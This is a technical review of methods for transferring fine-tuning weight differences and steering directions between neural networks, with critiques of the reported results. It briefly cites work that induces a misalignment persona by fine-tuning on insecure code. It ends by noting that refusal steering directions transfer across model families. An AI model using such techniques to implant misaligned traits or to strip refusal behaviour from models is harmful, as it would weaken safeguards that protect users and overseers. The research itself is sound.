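Adding the difference to B strengthens the response to x₂ instead of x₁, and subtracting it removes the response to x₂. Swapping the difference's entries first makes both operations act on the response to x₁, as intended.

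The same applies to a layer of any size. Let W₁ be the matrix that produces the hidden units, W₂ the matrix that reads them, and P a matrix that reorders the units. The network computes the same function after the change

W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

because it applies the same non-linear step to each unit separately. Ten hidden units already have 3,628,800 possible orders, and two pretraining runs have no reason to settle on the same one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reorder the units, which helps explain why chat vectors can work between descendants of one pretrained model.

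Real models are not exact reorderings of each other, because each learns some features the other lacks. They may also differ in width or number of layers, which makes it impossible to add or subtract their weights entry by entry.

### Matching units and attention heads

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, look for the reordering that best lines up two models of the same shape. Their method, TransFusion, uses only the weights and needs no data:

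1. In the feed-forward layers, pair each unit in model A with a unit in model B that has similar weights. The order in one layer affects the next, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairs stop changing.
2. In the attention layers, which consist of parallel parts called heads, pair whole heads first. The comparison uses the singular values of each head's matrices, because reordering units inside a head doesn't change them.
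3. Pair the units within each matched pair of heads. Matching all the units at once could mix units from different heads, and the reordered model would no longer compute the same function.
4. Wherever the network adds a block's input to its output, make sure that both have the same order.
5. Reorder A's weight difference in the same way and add it to B.

The matching is done once per pair of models and can then be reused for any number of weight differences. In a test with two versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, adding the reordered weight difference raised the second model's accuracy from 49.0% to 54.0% on satellite photographs and from 46.0% to 49.6% on house numbers. On textures and traffic signs, the gain was about one point or less. Without the reordering, the same weight difference lowered accuracy on house numbers by 22 points.

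These gains are small, given that fine-tuning had brought the first model above 95% on three of the four tasks. A reordering can only pair units one to one, but a feature that has its own unit in one model may be spread over several in another.

### Rotating the weight difference

A rotation can handle such cases, because it can match one unit with a combination of units. In mathematical terms it is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles, and reordering is a special case. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, use one orthogonal matrix U per layer and task:

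ΔW_B = Uᵀ ΔW_A U

The rotated difference has the same size and rank as the original. The method trains U on 100 labelled images per task so that the edited model gives the correct answers.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, find the rotations without labels. Their method, Theseus, runs the same images through both models and records the inputs and outputs of each matrix. It then calculates the rotation T_in that best turns A's inputs into B's, and the rotation T_out that does the same for the outputs. The translated difference is

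ΔW_B = T_outᵀ ΔW_A T_in

T_in and T_out can be rectangular, so the models may have different widths.

But activations may be the wrong thing to use for the output side. At each training step, the change to a matrix is proportional to −gᵀx, where the row vector x is the input to the matrix and the row vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A weight difference is the sum of many such products. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates T_in from the activations and T_out from the gradients g. Its method, BiCo, needs labelled examples because the loss depends on the correct answer.

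Son and colleagues tested translating the input side and the output side separately, using 100 images per task. Average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.2% when they translated only the input side, but rose to 70.5% with only the output side and 79.7% with both. BiCo also worked between CLIP models with 12 and 24 layers, pairing each layer with the one at the same relative depth. The average of the individual task scores rose from 73.0% to 83.2%, compared with 94.7% for direct fine-tuning.

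### Keeping entries that agree with the target's gradient

GradFix, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, doesn't translate the difference. It deletes the entries that seem likely to do harm:

1. Run a few labelled examples through the target model and find, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. Each example gets one vote.
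2. Keep an entry of the source's weight difference if its sign agrees with the majority, and set it to zero otherwise.
3. Multiply the result by α and add it to the target.

For example, suppose the difference is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the votes favour raising the first weight and lowering the other two. The third entry would raise its weight instead, so GradFix sets that entry to zero and adds (0.3, −0.2, 0).

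If the votes are right, a small enough step in this direction can't increase the loss. But the same is true of a random vector filtered the same way, so the guarantee doesn't show that anything has transferred from the source model.

One of the paper's comparisons raises the same doubt. Rinaldi and colleagues flipped the signs of the entries that disagreed instead of deleting them, so that every sign came from the target's gradient and only the sizes came from the source. Average accuracy was 64.2%, against 64.5% for the normal method. The source's signs seem to add little once the target's gradient is available. GradFix did beat fine-tuning on the same examples, which reached 59.9%. The sizes may carry useful information, or one well-chosen step may work better than that fine-tuning recipe. Filtering a random vector with the same mask would help to separate these explanations.

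### How much of the gain survives

The table compares the methods on image classification. Accuracy is averaged over five tasks in the first two rows and eight in the others. The TransFusion figures come from the GradFix experiments, which used the same models and tasks for both methods. The last column shows the improvement as a share of what direct fine-tuning achieves.

| Method | Data used for the transfer | Before | After | Direct fine-tuning | Share recovered |
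|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | None | 54.4% | 55.7% | 94.7% | 3% |
| GradFix | 1 labelled image per class | 54.4% | 64.5% | 94.7% | 25% |
| Theseus | 1,600 unlabelled images per task | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
| BiCo | 5 labelled images per class | 62.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% | 58% |
| Trained rotation | 100 labelled images per task | 51.8% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 95% |

The 95% can't be compared with the other figures because Kawamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the target on only the same 100 images per task. It also may not measure transfer. Each U has as many entries as the matrix it rotates and is trained on correct answers, so it could learn the task with little help from the source. Repeating the procedure with a random weight difference would test this.

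The improvement from Theseus depended on what the first model had learned, since a random difference sent through the same rotations left accuracy at about 59%. The translated difference also made further training faster, and a model that started from it needed 50 steps to reach the level that ordinary fine-tuning reached after 150.

With five images per class and two CLIP models of the same shape, Theseus gained 13.4 points in its original paper but only 6.7 in experiments by Son and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from α, because the original experiments chose the best value for each task and Son and colleagues did not search for one. The ranking of these methods could therefore change with the models and settings.

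### Tests on language models

Most of the language tests use models that classify text. Rinaldi and colleagues moved weight differences between the text encoders of two CLIP models, which raised scores on four classification tasks by 2.5 to 6.5 points. These encoders turn a sentence into a vector and can't write a reply.

The GradFix paper moved weight differences from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5, two versions of a Google text model. With 50 labelled examples per class, average accuracy on five tasks rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, about a third of the way to the 89.4% from direct fine-tuning. Simply adding the weight differences lowered accuracy slightly, to 42.1%. However, Google probably trained FLAN-T5 from a version of T5v1.1, in which case the two models share some pretraining and diverged through later training.

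The T5-3B and T5-Large models differ in size, so transfer between them is a better test. Theseus and BiCo moved weight differences from the larger model to the smaller one, and the researchers then trained a new classifier on the smaller model's activations. With 50 examples for both the alignment and the classifier, BiCo raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0%, while a fully fine-tuned T5-Large reached 86.8%. With 200 examples, the gain shrank to 5 points. These results show that the activations became more useful for the task, but not that the model's own answers changed. Rinaldi and colleagues also moved a summarisation difference from Flan-T5 to T5-v1.1 and tested the written output. Overlap with the reference summaries rose by 36.5% relative to the unchanged model, but these two models are probably related as well.

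*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the setting of the personality studies. It moved LoRA adapters between chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families without using any data. The method finds the 320 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix in both models, lines up the two sets, and projects the adapter onto the result. This assumes that the strongest direction in a Llama matrix has the same role as the strongest in the corresponding Qwen matrix, and so on down the ranking, which nothing in pretraining guarantees.

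Another problem with the published formula is that its alignment step always gives exactly the target's own directions, and its last step then projects the original adapter onto them without translating it. The multiplication in that last step is impossible for matrices of different sizes, so the experiments must have used some other version of the formula.

The results are also hard to interpret because there was little to transfer. On four multiple-choice tests and four models, adapters trained directly on the target improved accuracy by an average of 1.3% of its original value, and transferred adapters by 0.7%. (The paper's text gives 0.98% and 0.85%, which don't match its individual results.) In 13 of the 16 cases, the transferred adapter changed accuracy by less than half a percent of its original value. Two results for Llama-3.2-3B show how much the outcome varied:

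| Test | Base model | Adapter trained on Llama | Transferred adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 68.4% | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 56.6% | 60.9% | 56.7% |

Direct training helped most on HellaSwag, but almost none of that gain transferred. Transfer worked much better on ARC-Challenge, but a gain of 2.3 points on about 1,000 questions could partly be chance. Cross-LoRA is therefore weak evidence that adapters can move between model families.

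### Comparing what fine-tuning does to the outputs

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid having to match weights by comparing changes in outputs. They work with CLIP and similar models, which score how similar an image and a text are. For each task, they take a fixed set of images and class names, score every pair before and after fine-tuning, and subtract. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per class name. It has the same shape for every model, so tables from different models can be compared, added or subtracted.

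Park and Cho fine-tuned six models on eight tasks. Tables for the same task in different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks within one model. Related tasks were an exception. The two satellite photograph tasks had a similarity of 0.573 within one model, higher than the average for the same task in different models.

If each table consists of a part that all models share and an unrelated part of its own, a similarity of 0.473 means that the shared part makes up a little less than half of each table's squared norm.

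This was enough for a useful transfer. Park and Cho calculate a change to the target's last layer that reproduces another model's table as closely as possible. The edit ends up in the target's weights, but none of the source's weights enter the calculation. It requires 30 unlabelled images per class on average, along with the class names. They added two tasks at once, each from a different model:

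| Source of the two tables | First task | Second task | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged target) | 61.0% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Two other models | 79.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% |
| The target's own fine-tuning | 83.6% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Random numbers of the same size | 32.4% | 32.6% | 23.4% |

Tables from other models gave 80% and 74% of the gain from the target's own tables. Subtraction lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 61.0% to 25.8%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.7 points. Park and Cho compared their method with GradFix and Theseus on models of the same shape. Their method gained 20.9 and 15.7 points on the two tasks, GradFix gained 13.7 and 16.9, and Theseus gained less than one. Park and Cho added each weight difference at a quarter of its strength, which may have put Theseus at a disadvantage.

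### Where a behaviour's identity lies

These results suggest that a behaviour is the same in two models if it affects their responses in the same way, even if the weights behind it are quite different. Even on a single base model, two LoRA adapters for the same trait can have a cosine similarity near zero if they start from different random numbers. The weight changes also depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a LoRA adapter trained on insecure code changed the weights along a known misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. After full fine-tuning, the change along that direction had the opposite sign.

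The similarity of 0.473 may be higher than it would be for personality, though. All six models learned from the same labelled images, so their scores had to move towards the same correct answers. An extraverted reply has no single correct form, so two models could become more extraverted in different ways.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) provides more direct evidence, based on behaviour alone. It measured how personas change language models' answers and used one model's changes, multiplied by a single fitted number, to predict another's. On new questions, the prediction explained between 38% and 70% of the second model's changes, with a median of 47%. Predictions from an earlier checkpoint of the second model explained 62% to 79%. Personas therefore have partly similar effects in different models, but even a perfect copy of one model's persona effects would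 differ noticeably from the other model's own.

### No transfer of a personality trait found

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that moved a personality trait between unrelated models by transferring weights. The searches didn't cover blogs or forums, where someone may have tried it. Sun and colleagues moved their trait vectors only to descendants of the same Llama model, such as a Korean version.

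The results on image classifiers don't show whether a trait can be moved between language models with different pretraining. A classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, while a trait has to show in the wording of many different replies without making them incoherent. Language model families also split text into different tokens, so the rows of the matrices that convert between tokens and activations don't match from one family to another.

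Even if the translation worked, it might be unnecessary. GradFix and BiCo need labelled examples to calculate the target's gradients. For extraversion, these would be extraverted replies, and anyone who has enough of them can train an adapter on the target directly. Someone who has only the source model could use it to write the examples. *GRAFT* (2026) describes an existing method that does this, Trans-LoRA, in which the source model and its adapter generate training data for a new adapter on the target. This takes another training run for each target, but the two models' weights don't have to correspond.

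Activation steering may be an easier way to move behaviour between models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) fits a map from one language model's activations to another's and uses it to transfer steering directions. When the map's training data included unlabelled prompts related to the task, directions for refusal worked essentially as well after the transfer as before, both within and across model families. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights also steered one with 70 billion. Random directions had almost no effect. Refusal resembles a personality trait much more than recognising traffic signs does, although a model either refuses or doesn't, while warmth and extraversion come in degrees.
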